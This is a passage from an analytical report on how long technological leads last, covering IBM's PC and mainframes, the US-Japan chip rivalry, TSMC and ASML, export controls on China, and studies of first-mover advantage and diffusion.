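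IBM replaced the System/360 with the System/370 in 1970, while the Soviets were still copying the 360, and the Soviet Union was still working on its version of the 370 in the second half of the decade. A design on paper also helped the Soviets less with computers than it had with the atomic bomb, because building thousands of computers required mass-producing reliable circuits and disk drives. The Soviet bloc's factories eventually built more than 15,000 Ryad machines, which took hardly any business from IBM.

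### The personal computer

IBM's managers paid little attention to personal computers in the 1970s because the buyers were mostly hobbyists. That changed when office workers began buying the Apple II to run VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program. IBM was used to entering a market second and winning it through its salesmen. But its normal development process took years, so it let a small group in Boca Raton, Florida, work outside its usual rules and gave them about a year to produce a computer.

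The group met the deadline by buying existing parts. The processor came from Intel, a chip maker, and the operating system, the basic software that other programs run on, came from Microsoft, which then had about thirty employees. IBM published the technical details so that other companies could make programs and accessories. The BIOS, a small built-in program that connects the hardware to the operating system, was almost the only part that belonged to IBM alone.

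The IBM PC went on sale in August 1981. The official forecast was about 200,000 sales, but IBM eventually sold several million of the first models. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

Compaq, a new company in Texas, could buy the same processor as IBM, and the same operating system because IBM's contract left Microsoft free to sell to anyone. To make a computer that ran the same programs as IBM's, it needed only a legal copy of the BIOS, which its engineers wrote without seeing IBM's code. Its first machine was on sale by early 1983. The Soviet bloc took many years to copy the System/360 because it had to make nearly everything itself.

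IBM made this worse by ending the PC division's independence. Bresnahan and colleagues explain that the division's occasional failures, such as a home computer with an absurd keyboard, threatened the reputation for reliability that sold mainframes, and that its sales through shops took commissions away from IBM's own sales force. In 1985 IBM put the division back under normal management, which was slow and preferred expensive products. In 1986 Compaq became the first company to sell a PC with Intel's new 386 processor. The next year IBM launched the PS/2, which used an internal design that IBM controlled and did not accept older expansion cards. Other makers agreed on their own standard in 1988, and customers followed them. By the early 1990s Microsoft's Windows set the standard for the industry.

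No one had to build a better mainframe for this to happen. A rival mainframe maker had to persuade customers to give up programs they depended on, but someone buying a PC for spreadsheets had no such programs to replace. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) call this indirect entry, in which a new kind of computer serves buyers whom the leader neglects, improves in that market for years, and only later competes for the leader's own customers.

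That competition reached the mainframe in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when companies began moving work to networks of smaller computers, according to Bresnahan (1996). The threat came more from makers of minicomputers (mid-sized machines) and workstations (powerful desktop machines) than from PC makers, according to Bresnahan and colleagues. So the PC ended IBM's control over the direction of computing, and a wider group of small machines reduced the value of what IBM had left.

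IBM lost $2.8 billion in 1991, $5 billion in 1992 and $8.1 billion in 1993. Its managers planned to split it into separate businesses, much as the Justice Department had once wanted, but Louis Gerstner cancelled the plan after becoming chief executive in April 1993.

### How much antitrust did

Wu, a legal scholar, makes the strongest case that the lawsuit mattered even though the government never won it. IBM's decision to price software separately gave independent software companies a market, and Watson attributes that decision to antitrust in his autobiography. Wu also thinks fear of the courts kept IBM from demanding exclusive rights to Microsoft's operating system in 1980 and led it to turn down 10% of Microsoft in 1986. By then, IBM's lawyers were involved in almost every decision, and its staff could not discuss market share plainly.

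Several economists disagree. Robert Crandall and Charles Jackson, whom Wu criticises, doubt that a suit that the government filed in 1969 and dropped in 1982 could have contributed much to the changes in the industry. Franklin Fisher and his co-authors argued in 1983 that IBM had priced software separately to control its costs. Levy and Welzer think the suit did harm. In their view, IBM expected the courts to limit its market share, so it raised prices while it could and accepted the loss of customers, then cut prices once it seemed likely to win the case.

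Levy and Welzer's figures only partly support this explanation. As they would expect, IBM's computers were more expensive than comparable ones in 1971 and about 20% cheaper in 1981 to 1983. But IBM already charged 30% to 40% more than its competitors in 1967, when the investigation had just begun, and the estimates for 1971 are no higher. Much of the fall in IBM's overall share probably came from minicomputers, a growing business that it entered late.

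Wu is convincing about software. Someone would eventually have sold it separately, but the threat of the suit made that happen sooner, and the companies that supplied programs for the PC in 1981 benefited. His account of the PC itself is weaker. He mentions that IBM tried to buy a competing operating system, which a company terrified of owning one is unlikely to have done. The Boca Raton group also had a deadline, which is a simpler explanation for its use of other companies' parts. Apple had already shown that there was a market for small computers, so IBM would have faced competition from them even if it had never been sued.

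### How long IBM's dominance lasted

IBM lost control of the computer industry but still sells mainframes descended from the System/360. When the U.S. Department of Justice agreed in the mid-1990s to end most of the 1956 decree, it made an exception for those mainframes and one line of smaller computers, because IBM might still have market power there.

IBM had no technical lead in 1952, because the UNIVAC was already on sale. Time to rival was 11 years for the System/360, from 1964 until Amdahl's compatible mainframe, and less than two years for the PC. Time to lost majority depends on the market. IBM's share of all data-processing revenue fell below half between 1968 and 1972, 16 to 20 years after IBM entered the business, but it still had almost three-quarters of mainframe sales in 1983, after 31 years.

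## Semiconductors: from American dominance to a few indispensable suppliers, 1959 to 2026

IBM's mainframe customers stayed because their programs would not run on other computers. Memory chip makers could not keep customers this way, because a chip from Toshiba did the same job as one from Texas Instruments. Computer makers bought whichever was cheaper or failed less often. The lead in chips has changed hands several times since 1959. The cost of staying near the front has risen so much that very few companies still try, and they all depend on one Dutch company for a machine that nobody else can make.

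### How Japan overtook the United States

Two American companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, developed the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, putting many transistors on one piece of silicon. According to Bartl's *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, American companies dominated the world market from 1959 until 1986. Foreign firms could learn the basics early, since AT&T had licensed the transistor to nearly anyone who asked.

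Japanese companies did best in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Intel sold the first successful DRAM in 1970. According to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996), the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. According to Bartl, Japan was ahead by 1981. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports a larger fall in the American share, from 100% in 1975 to 5% in 1986. But it counts only sales in the United States by companies that made chips for others, which excludes IBM, the world's largest chip producer in the mid-1980s, because IBM used its chips in its own computers.

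DRAMs made up only 7% of the chip market in 1985, but American companies lost ground in other chips too. According to Wikipedia's *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, the American share of the world market for mass-produced chips fell from 55% in 1978 to 44% in 1987, while Japan's rose from 28% to 50%. The Cato Institute puts the American share in 1985 at just under half and Japan's at 40%. The two sources differ on when Japan moved ahead, but both show that the United States had lost its majority by the mid-1980s or soon after.

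Irwin thinks the many Americans who blamed Japan's trade ministry, MITI, for organising the attack greatly exaggerated its role. Japanese chip makers often belonged to groups that included a large bank, which helped them get through bad years. American firms faced high interest rates and a strong dollar, were slow to adopt new manufacturing methods, and had trouble with quality. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory chips from both countries, announced that the best American chips failed several times as often as the worst Japanese ones.

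Computer sales dipped in 1985 and the memory market shrank by 60%. Every American company that sold DRAMs to others left the business, except Texas Instruments and Micron, a small firm in Idaho. Intel left and concentrated on microprocessors. The slump hurt Japanese companies as well. Irwin cites a government estimate that three-quarters of the American firms' lost revenue that year came from weak demand and only a quarter from lost market share.

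### The 1986 agreement and the American recovery

In June 1985 Micron formally accused Japanese exporters of dumping, meaning selling below a fair price. Other American firms complained that Japan kept them out of its home market. In 1984 American firms had 83% of chip sales in the United States and 55% in Europe, but 11% in Japan. On 2 September 1986 Japan agreed to stop the dumping. In a secret letter it acknowledged the American industry's expectation of reaching slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. President Reagan judged that Japan was doing too little, and in April 1987 he put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

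The agreement helped Japanese memory makers more than American ones. MITI could raise export prices only by pressing companies to export less, which made memory scarce and expensive. Japanese firms reportedly earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from one type of DRAM. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, finds that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, about 90% of them Japanese, and did not apply in Japan, where computer makers could still buy cheap chips. High prices also attracted South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover.

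The United States regained first place in world chip sales in about 1993. Foreign companies had also reached 20.2% of the Japanese market by the end of 1992, so the agreement's supporters had some reason to claim success. Irwin argues, however, that American firms recovered because they had moved from memory to microprocessors and specialised chips, a shift that had little to do with the agreement. By then Japanese firms were competing with South Korean firms in memory, and Samsung became the largest DRAM maker during the 1990s. American companies have had roughly half of world chip sales for most of the time since, but they have never won back the memory market.

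### How Intel lost the manufacturing lead to TSMC

Chip makers improve their manufacturing methods in steps called process generations, or nodes. Each generation fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before, and a new one used to arrive about every two years. Companies name generations in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number once described the size of a feature on the chip, but it is now closer to a brand name. Intel's "10-nanometre" process, for example, packed transistors about as densely as the "7-nanometre" process of its rival TSMC.

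Intel was at or near the front of chip manufacturing from the early 1990s, though IBM and others sometimes introduced a new technique first. Its lead was clearest between 2007 and 2014. In 2011 Intel announced chips whose transistors stood up from the surface like fins, and it began selling them in 2012. TSMC and Samsung did not sell an equivalent until about 2015.

Intel had planned its 10-nanometre generation for 2016 but could not sell it in volume until 2019, because too many of the chips were faulty. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) began large-scale production of its comparable generation in 2018 and has stayed ahead.

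TSMC had started in 1987, well behind the leaders. Unusually, it made only chips that other companies had designed, so its customers did not have to fear it as a competitor. When smartphones created a huge new demand for processors, much of the work went to TSMC, and Apple's orders helped pay for each new generation of manufacturing technology. Intel still dominated processors for personal computers, but it had declined to make the chip for the first iPhone. IBM had lost its hold on computing in much the same way, through a market it at first thought unimportant.

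In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies could make chips at or near the most advanced generation. One after another, they decided that the next generation would cost more than they could earn from it. GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, stopped work on its 7-nanometre process in 2018. A new factory for the most advanced chips now costs about $20 billion or more, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel build such factories.

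### Why ASML has no rival

All three of those manufacturers buy their most important machines from ASML, a Dutch company. These lithography machines use light to print a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Most factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the better machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, can print the smallest patterns in fewer steps, and only ASML sells machines that use it.

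The machine first has to create EUV light, which no ordinary lamp or laser can produce. It fires a powerful laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma at about 200,000°C that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and each set takes months. Every mirror absorbs about a third of the light that hits it, so the source has to be very powerful for enough light to reach the wafer. The machine must also align each layer of the chip with the one below to within a few nanometres while processing more than a hundred wafers an hour, day and night.

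Anyone copying ASML's EUV machines would therefore need parts that ASML doesn't make itself. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, and some, like Zeiss, are the only companies in the world able to make their parts. A copier would also need to know how to keep the parts working together. Engineers learned much of this by fixing faults over many years, and it isn't in the drawings. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001. It told Reuters, in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), that it needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped fund ASML's EUV work by buying its shares in 2012. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led lithography before ASML, gave up on EUV during those two decades.

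Intel then started using EUV in production about four years later than TSMC and Samsung. It could have bought the machines, but access to them did not make up for its delay in using them.

### Export controls

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one to a customer there. In 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which limits the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. The Dutch government extended its ban to the best DUV machines in 2023. Reuters describes the aim as keeping China at least a generation behind.

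Governments decide who may buy ASML's machines, and the company has had little say, even though it is the sole supplier and charges around $250 million for a machine. Washington has influence over the Dutch company partly because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and American law can reach foreign products that contain American technology.

Chinese companies responded by buying the machines they could still get. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

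China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses DUV machines to make advanced chips by printing each fine layer in several passes. Every pass adds cost and another chance of error. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of SMIC's advanced chips work, against the usual 80%. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says "they are not able to shrink any more" with these tools. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* cites an assessment that the best Chinese-made phone processor of late 2025 performed like one from a leading Android phone three years older. The electronics company Huawei, which designed that processor, hopes to get round the limit by rearranging the circuits. It forecasts that by 2031 its chips will have as many transistors per area as a 1.4-nanometre generation, the Russian technology site iXBT reports. The forecast doesn't cover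 how many of the chips will work or what they will cost.

SMIC was behind TSMC before the controls. It began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and produced 7-nanometre chips by 2022, in both cases about four years after TSMC reached a similar stage. The controls have probably not widened this gap much so far, but they seem to have stopped it from closing, and they have made advanced Chinese chips scarce and expensive.

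### China's own machines

A Shanghai company began manufacturing immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind, in 2026, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. It plans to deliver five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to Choi Won-jin of Newspim, a South Korean news service. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. JPMorgan analysts cautioned that a factory needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, and that building these is much harder than producing a few machines. China's leading DUV machine also contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on the Financial Times.

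China is further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using parts from old equipment and second-hand dealers. It fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is the size of a school bus. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, mainly because the team could not get optics as good as those from Zeiss. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

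In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts and promised commercial production in three to five years. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, the real gap is probably wider, because Langdao appears to have measured its light at the plasma, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said China had also claimed a new DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

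Estimates therefore range from 2030 to well after 2036, partly because they refer to different achievements. A prototype that makes a few working chips in 2030 would be much less advanced than a machine that TSMC would buy. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should need less time, because it knows the method works and can study parts of existing machines.

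### Whether the controls prolong the lead

American supporters of tighter controls want to pass the MATCH Act, a bill that would stop ASML and other toolmakers from selling most DUV machines to China or servicing the ones already there. In December 2026 Congress was deciding whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), servicing is now the main source of leverage over China, because Chinese companies have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but their yields would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

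The Dutch government opposes the bill and wants to decide on Dutch exports itself. ASML would lose a large market, and its chief executive argues that tighter controls would push China to develop rival machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers won more than a quarter of their home market in 2026, up from less than a tenth five years earlier. Chinese orders have also helped to fund the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. A lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times says that if ASML's engineers left, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

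China was trying to become self-sufficient before the controls. It published its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, three years before the United States first pressured the Dutch. But Chinese factories would have had little reason to buy a worse local machine while they could buy ASML's. China's big drive to recruit foreign chip experts also began in 2019, the year the EUV ban took effect. The controls have most likely extended the leaders' advantage by several years but also given China a protected market in which to learn.

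Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery failed partly because smugglers could get the machines out. An EUV machine is harder to smuggle because it weighs 180 tons, and it needs constant support from ASML, the only company that makes it. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that American officials worried in June 2026 that one had reached China anyway, though ASML denied shipping one. Export controls have been much less effective at stopping engineers from changing employers, which Parliament also struggled to prevent in the eighteenth century.

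### Can a rival steal the lead?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argue that even spying no longer helps latecomers much. Many theorists of international relations assume that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader spent years developing, but the Gillis say weapons have become so complex that copying them saves neither time nor money. The more parts a weapon has, the more ways they can interfere with one another, and a tiny flaw can ruin the whole. Finding and fixing such flaws takes experienced teams, and stealing the plans doesn't provide their knowledge.

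Before the First World War, Germany built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, although it had probably stolen a good deal of information about them. Engines were one of the main obstacles. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a failure rate of 0.1% is too high for a fighter with a single engine.

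The Gillis wrote about weapons, but chip making is a good test of their claim because it is at least as complex and companies regularly steal from one another. China's EUV project supports the claim. It employs former ASML staff, including the former head of light-source technology, and about 100 graduates who are filmed taking machine parts apart and reassembling them. It still had not produced a working chip by the end of 2025. The people involved said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, who went bankrupt and kept working in Beijing.

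SMIC's history supports the same conclusion. TSMC accused it of stealing manufacturing secrets in the early 2000s, and SMIC paid to settle in 2005 and again in 2009. A decade later, SMIC was still about four years behind TSMC.

Samsung is harder to reconcile with the Gillis' argument. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then caught up with TSMC on fin-shaped transistors and briefly passed it in about 2015. A Taiwanese court found that he had revealed TSMC's secrets and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Samsung had the factories, the machines and thousands of experienced engineers, so one well-informed person could be very useful to it. Liang moved to SMIC in 2017, and SMIC reached 14 and then 7 nanometres under his leadership.

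Recent cases in Taiwan show that people are still trying to steal chipmaking secrets, but give little evidence of how much theft helps. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to ten years in prison for obtaining secrets of its 2-nanometre process. He had moved to the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, and persuaded former colleagues to photograph documents for him. According to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026), he wanted to help his new employer sell more equipment to TSMC. The court fined the branch NT$150 million (about $5 million). In July, Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had rejected two of the appeals.

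In a separate case earlier that month, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). They found him while investigating a suspected espionage network with links to the Chinese military. Even if the charge is true, instructions for a process that relies on EUV machines are of limited use to a country that doesn't have those machines.

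This makes China an imperfect test of the Gillis' argument. China has trouble copying advanced chips both because they are complex and because it can't buy the equipment, and nobody can separate the two effects. Changes of leader among companies that could buy the equipment are more informative. Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory, Koreans overtook the Japanese, and TSMC overtook Intel. In each case the follower had been making chips for years and bought its machines from much the same suppliers as the leader. The Gillis seem right that joining the leading group has become very hard. Within that group, though, complexity did not protect Intel, which fell behind on a process it had designed itself.

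### How long the chip leads lasted

| Lead | Start | Time to rival | Time to lost majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip industry | 1959 | 22 years | about 26 years |
| American DRAM makers | 1970 | about 11 years | 8 to 11 years |
| Intel's manufacturing process | early 1990s | about 25 years | does not apply |
| TSMC's manufacturing process | 2018 | 8 years so far | 8 years so far |
| ASML's EUV machines | 2019 | 7 years so far | 7 years so far |

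Japan counts as the rival to the American industry from 1981, when it took the lead in DRAMs, although American microprocessors had no equal then or for long afterwards. The United States lost its majority in about 1985 but regained first place eight years later.

Intel's 25-year lead is the least certain figure in the table. Counting only from 2007, when nobody disputed that it was ahead, gives 11 years. Market share doesn't show how long the lead lasted, because Intel made chips almost entirely for itself and still sold most of the world's PC processors after its factories had fallen behind.

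TSMC and ASML still hold their leads, so their figures are minimums. Samsung and Intel are close enough behind TSMC that it could lose its lead after one bad generation, as Intel did. No company is that close behind ASML. If China's machine makes its first chips in 2030, ASML will have been alone for 11 years, and a machine as good as ASML's would come later still.

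## What the cases and larger studies show together

The table lists thirteen leads in the six technologies, in the order in which they began. All durations are in years.

| Holder | Start | Time to rival | Time to lost majority | Main cause of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulton and Watt, steam engines | 1775 | 25 | does not apply | patent expired |
| Britain, steam engines | 1775 | about 50 | at most 65 | foreign makers learned the trade and improved on it |
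| Britain, submarine cables | 1851 | 50 | 57 to 72 | foreign cables, then shortwave radio |
| Bell, telephones | 1876 | 18 | 31 | patents expired |
| AT&T, telephone service | 1921 | 50 | 63 | regulators and antitrust |
| United States, atomic bomb | 1945 | 4 | more than 30 | Soviet bomb project, helped by spies |
| IBM, mainframes | 1952 | 11 (from 1964) | 16 to 20 for all computing, more than 31 for mainframes | compatible copies, then smaller computers |
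| American firms, all chips | 1959 | 22 | about 26 | Japanese competition |
| American firms, DRAM | 1970 | about 11 | 8 to 11 | Japanese competition |
| IBM, personal computers | 1981 | less than 2 | no reliable figure | legal copies |
| Intel, chip manufacturing | early 1990s | about 25 | does not apply | its own delays |
| TSMC, chip manufacturing | 2018 | 8 so far | 8 so far | still ahead |
| ASML, EUV machines | 2019 | 7 so far | 7 so far | still ahead |

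Eleven of these leads have ended. The shortest lasted less than two years before an equal rival appeared, the longest lasted about 50, and the median was 22. Some of these figures depend heavily on what counts as the start of a lead or as an equal rival. Under other definitions, Intel's lead could be 11 years instead of 25, and Britain's lead in cables could be 75 years instead of 50.

In most of the cases, the leader kept most of the market for years after a rival caught up. The American makers of memory chips (DRAM) are the exception, because nothing tied their customers to them.

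### What the longer leads had in common

Most of the firms that led for a long time had legal protection. Patents protected Boulton and Watt and the early Bell company, and regulators protected AT&T from competition. The IBM PC had hardly any protection, and competitors matched it in less than two years.

A patent binds only people whom a court can reach, and no law could have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The long leads of legally protected firms are therefore weak evidence of how long one country can stay ahead of another.

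Control of a chokepoint can protect a lead across borders. It kept Britain ahead in cables and still protects ASML. But some of these leads had both a chokepoint and legal protection. Britain's position rested partly on exclusive landing rights, and regulators let AT&T control its local lines, a chokepoint, until 1971. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of the two.

Unwritten know-how also slows rivals. In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel described how engineers get it. Much of what they need is too specialised for anyone to publish, so they either work it out themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask other specialists. Those most likely to know are engineers at competing firms.

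This favours followers who already have good engineers, as Samsung did when it caught up with TSMC. But know-how doesn't protect a leader from its own mistakes. Intel fell behind even though it had as much know-how as anyone.

The follower's determination probably matters as much as any of these factors. The American bomb monopoly was short largely because Stalin gave the Soviet project's leaders whatever they asked for, while French manufacturers were in no hurry to match Britain's steam power.

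The later leads were also shorter. The median length was 50 years for the five that began before 1930, and 11 years for the six that began after 1940 and have ended. But most of the older leads were protected by patents, landing rights or regulators, so we can't tell from these cases whether leads shortened because times changed or only because the kind of lead did.

### Famous leads and forgotten ones

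The thirteen cases in the table are not independent. Japanese memory makers ended both American chip leads in the same few years, and Boulton and Watt's lead was part of Britain's. Eleven of the thirteen holders are British or American. A more serious problem is that the table leaves out any lead that has been forgotten.

Short leads are missing even within the six technologies. Remington Rand led with its UNIVAC computer from 1951 until IBM caught up. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) dates IBM's first sale to 1953 and its dominance to 1955. That lead of two to four years has no row in the table because histories of the mainframe are mostly histories of IBM.

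Golder and Tellis, two marketing researchers, measured how much this sort of forgetting matters. Earlier researchers had found that the first firm in a market usually kept a large share of it, about 30% on average. Many of them used a database called PIMS, which covered only surviving firms and relied on how those firms described themselves. About 52% of the firms said they had been among the pioneers of their market, and these included several competitors in the same market.

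Golder and Tellis drew on 450 articles and 125 books, many of them written while each market was new. These sources covered 50 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders, and the researchers could identify the first seller of 36 of them. Of those 36 pioneers, 17 (47%) had failed, meaning that they no longer sold that kind of product under the original brand.

The average pioneer had 10% of its market in 1990, counting failures as zero. Golder and Tellis found that leaving out the failures raised the average to 19%, nearly doubling the apparent reward for being first. They think most of the remaining gap between 19% and 30% comes from firms that wrongly believed they had been first. Around thirty companies were already making copying machines when Xerox entered the market in 1959, though many people think of it as the pioneer of office copying.

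They also drew three separate samples. In one, made up of seven products with well-known pioneers, including the telephone, the pioneers held 21% of their markets on average. In another, made up of 17 recent consumer products chosen without regard to fame, the pioneers held 6%. The table of thirteen leads resembles the sample of famous pioneers, so it probably makes leads look longer than they usually are.

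Pioneers were by definition the first market leaders. In the 16 product categories that began after the Second World War, they kept the lead for a median of five years. The average was 12 years because a few pioneers led for much longer.

The firms that did well were those Golder and Tellis call early leaders, which had the largest market share when sales started to grow quickly. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% of them had failed, and 53% still led their market in 1990, compared with 11% of pioneers. Golder and Tellis attribute their success to the money and effort they put into building a mass market. IBM fits this description well in mainframes.

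Most of the products studied were household goods such as detergent and canned milk, where brand loyalty matters more than engineering. Pioneers of durable goods, where technology changes faster, failed more than twice as often as pioneers of nondurable goods (67% against 28%).

### How fast rivals enter

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) provides the best evidence that leads have shortened. It measured the time between a product's first sale and the arrival of competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

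Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which removed much of the first firm's advantage. Growing markets also contributed, since a bigger market has room for more sellers. A handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), also concludes that competitors now seem to respond faster, both by imitating products and by offering substitutes.

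There are two reasons not to take 3.4 years as the length of a modern lead. First, it measures the time until any competitor arrives, even a small one with a worse product, rather than an equal. By that measure, Britain's lead in cables would have ended long before 1901. Second, the end date of the data may lower the figure. If Agarwal and Gort's data stop in 1986, a product that went on sale in 1980 can show a gap of six years at most, and products that still had no competitor may be missing altogether. Still, the cutoff seems unlikely to explain a fall from 33 years to 3.4.

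Information spreads even faster. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms about how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew how it worked in detail within about a year of its development. Many rivals must therefore have known about a product before it went on sale.

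Rivals can know about a product long before they can make it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) cites an earlier study by Mansfield and two co-authors, which found that imitating a product cost about two-thirds as much as developing it, and that patents raised the cost of imitation. The Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb by the end of 1945 but needed nearly four more years to test a copy.

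Adams and colleagues measured the spread of knowledge by how long people take to cite one another. They used about 2.4 million scientific papers from 110 American universities and 230,000 from the 200 American firms that spent the most on research. The most common delay before one firm's scientists cited another firm's paper was 3.3 years, and for patents from the same firms it was 4.8 years. Average delays were about twice as long, because some citations come very late.

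Citations show only roughly when people learned of an idea, since an engineer may use it for years without citing it, and a patent examiner may add a citation to something the inventor never read. The differences between industries are probably more reliable than the measured delays. Science took about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest, and it spread sooner in industries whose firms did a lot of their own research. That fits the history of chips, where the followers who caught up were already experienced manufacturers.

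### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Countries take much longer than firms to adopt a new technology. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. They also found that newer technologies spread faster. Two later studies, which covered more technologies in 139 countries, found almost the same average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimated 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse* estimated 41 years for 31.

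These averages don't show how long a leading country can expect to stay ahead, because they include very poor countries and count from the date of invention. Britain's nearest followers in steam were building good engines long before most of the world had any.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences in how much countries use a given technology have shrunk by about 4% a year on average. At that rate a gap takes 17 years to halve. Gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

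Sytsma's model for RAND assumes a much faster rate of 15% a year, but that rate applies to the quality of a technology, not to how much a country uses it. The dated leads allow a rough test. At 15% a year, a leader that starts out twice as good as its follower is 14% better after 11 years and 3% better after 22. Few customers would notice a 3% difference, so the rate fits the middle case in the table, at 22 years, fairly well, but it is far too slow for the IBM PC.

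A technology can also arrive in a country without coming into general use there. *How do new technologies diffuse* estimates that developing economies use new technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and colleagues found that the same countries tend to rank high or low across technologies. A country that is good at using new technologies seems to stay good at it, whoever invented them.

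### The odds of keeping a lead for five years

The averages are easier to compare when converted into the chance that a lead lasts a given time. If a lead has the same chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted, and the average lead lasts *m* years, the chance that a lead lasts at least *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*).

If leads last 33 years on average, as Agarwal and Gort found for products around 1900, a lead has about a 3% chance of ending in any one year and an 86% chance of lasting five years. If they last 3.4 years, the average for 1967 to 1986, a lead has about a 25% chance of ending in any one year and a 23% chance of lasting five years.

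The same calculation for the thirteen leads needs one adjustment because TSMC and ASML are still ahead. Dividing the total years by thirteen would treat their leads as finished, so the standard method is to divide the total, including their years so far, by the eleven leads that have ended. This gives an average of about 26 years, or 15 years for the leads that began after 1940.

| Source of the average | Average lead (years) | Chance of lasting five years |
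|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Gort, around 1900 | 33 | 86% |
| The thirteen leads | 26 | 82% |
| Leads in the table that began after 1940 | 15 | 72% |
| Golder and Tellis, products since the Second World War | 12 | 66% |
| Agarwal and Gort, 1967 to 1986 | 3.4 | 23% |

A real lead is more likely to end in some years than in others. Boulton and Watt's was almost certain to last until 1800 and then end. The American bomb monopoly could hardly have ended in 1946, because the Soviet Union did not yet have the uranium it needed. In cases like these, the chance of losing the lead is small at first and grows as rivals get closer. Most leads then last close to the average time, so nearly all would last at least five years if the average were 33 years, but hardly any would if it were 3.4.

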